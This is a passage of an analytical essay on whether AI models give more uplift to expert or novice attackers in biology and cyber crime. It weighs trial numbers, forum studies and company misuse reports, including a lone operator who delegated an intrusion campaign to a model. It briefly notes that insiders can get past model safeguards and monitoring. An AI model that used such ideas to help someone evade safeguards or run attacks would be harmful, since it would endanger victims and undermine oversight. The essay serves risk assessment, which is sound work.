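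Some people worry more about experts because experts are closest to success. A person who fails because of one gap in knowledge can succeed once a model fills it, but a beginner who gets the same answer still has many other gaps. Trained scientists were also behind some of the best-known biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds the concern that insiders can get past checks and monitoring that would stop an outsider, making safeguards on the model less effective.

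The same camp also argues that people who can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers should benefit from a new model before beginners do. If governments wait for a trial in which novices succeed, trained people may already have been benefiting for months or years. On this view, trials of experts would give an earlier warning.

The opposing argument is that novices far outnumber experts. If the wish to cause mass harm is about as common among scientists as among everyone else, nearly all the people who have it are untrained. Trained people also tend to have colleagues, employers and checks that may expose a dangerous person, while a novice working alone has none of these. A small increase in each novice's tiny chance of success can then add more total risk than a large increase for a few experts.

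The strength of this argument depends on the novices' success rate, which nobody can measure directly. At a rate of 0.1%, a control group of 1,000 people would produce one success on average, and the largest laboratory trial had 76 controls. If the true rates were 0.01% without a model and 0.02% with one, the model would add an average of a tenth of a success among the 1,000 novices instead of one. The size of the novice row depends on the far tail of ability, where different curves give very different answers. In the example, 998 of the 1,000 novices still fail with a model. Each failure gives the police or a neighbour a chance to notice, though some failures will hurt people.

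The argument about timing is strongest for physical work, where users still need their own skill. It is weak where a model can do the whole task, because experts and novices then gain the ability at the same time, and watching experts gives no early warning. Models are already close to doing some simulated cyber tasks entirely on their own.

Both camps usually pay too little attention to the middle row. With these numbers, people with some relevant training add as many successes as the other two groups combined. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices. The middle row's total depends on an invented count of people who try, but this group is larger than the expert group and much better prepared than the novices. Many volunteers in the 2025 trials resemble its members.

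### What criminals have done with models

Criminals do not enrol in trials, but forums and the accounts that AI companies ban provide some evidence of how they use AI. In 2025 this evidence mostly pointed to small gains. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the people the company had banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat-intelligence engineering team, described the cases his team had disrupted as "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV.

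Google was more worried about beginners, reporting in 2025 that a criminal market in AI tools had matured and was lowering the barrier for less sophisticated actors. But the existence of a market does not show that buyers succeed, and a study of their conversations found little sign that they did.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Low-skill criminals gained little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they needed. Most of those who benefited were already skilled, and used chatbots to check errors and look up routine code. The clearest disruption was in work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts and some kinds of fraud.

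Tutoring research helps explain this result. The measured gain from a tutor is smaller when the control group already has good support, and ready-made scripts are very good support for low-skill criminals. Hughes and colleagues also conclude that people overstate the role of unrestricted chatbots as hacking instructors. Newcomers value the company and identity they get from a community as much as its knowledge, and a chatbot supplies only the knowledge. Forum posts are a biased source, though, because criminals who have found a profitable use for AI have reason to keep quiet about it.

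The companies' findings became more alarming in 2026, while models improved quickly. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to use on an industrial scale. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described individuals and small groups who had each sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. One politically motivated person, apparently acting alone, targeted European political parties, news media and their suppliers, and took about 140,000 records from a single platform.

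Many of these operators were delegating to the model rather than learning from it. Anthropic found that they often set a general goal and left the details to the AI, without necessarily understanding the systems they had entered. Tutoring figures cannot predict the results of this kind of delegation. Not all of the operators were novices, either. One group included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company, and other cases involved experienced criminals and suspected state agents.

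*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to a count. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scores each from 0 to 100 on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation.

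Better detection may explain some of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. But if it explained all of the rise and the mix of users had not changed, the company would have had to improve its detection of riskier accounts about two and a half times as much as its detection of the others.

The weak correlation with skill is harder to interpret. The team included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so people who tried briefly and gave up are probably missing. Leaving out the least capable narrows the range of skill, which weakens any correlation, as recruiting only novices does in a trial. In addition, the score measures how concerning an account's activity was, not whether an attack worked.

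A well-documented case of one person running a campaign that used to need a team shows that this is possible. Such cases can't show how much the model added, because there is no similar criminal without a model for comparison. They also can't show how often people succeed. Ten successful campaigns could come from 20 attempts or from 10,000, and data on banned accounts leave out everyone who used another company's model or escaped notice. Anthropic states that it chose its cases because they were notable rather than typical.

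Outside cyber crime, the people in these cases were mostly trained. The weapons developers that Anthropic describes already had expertise in their hardware, and all five of its biology cases involved working scientists, whom the company does not accuse of intending harm. This fits the view that trained people matter most in biology, but it is weak evidence, because a novice whom the safeguards stop at the first question does not make a notable case, and a company can see conversations but not laboratory work. Companies could help show how many people try and fail by publishing how many accounts they block in each field, how skilled the users appear to be and how far they had got.
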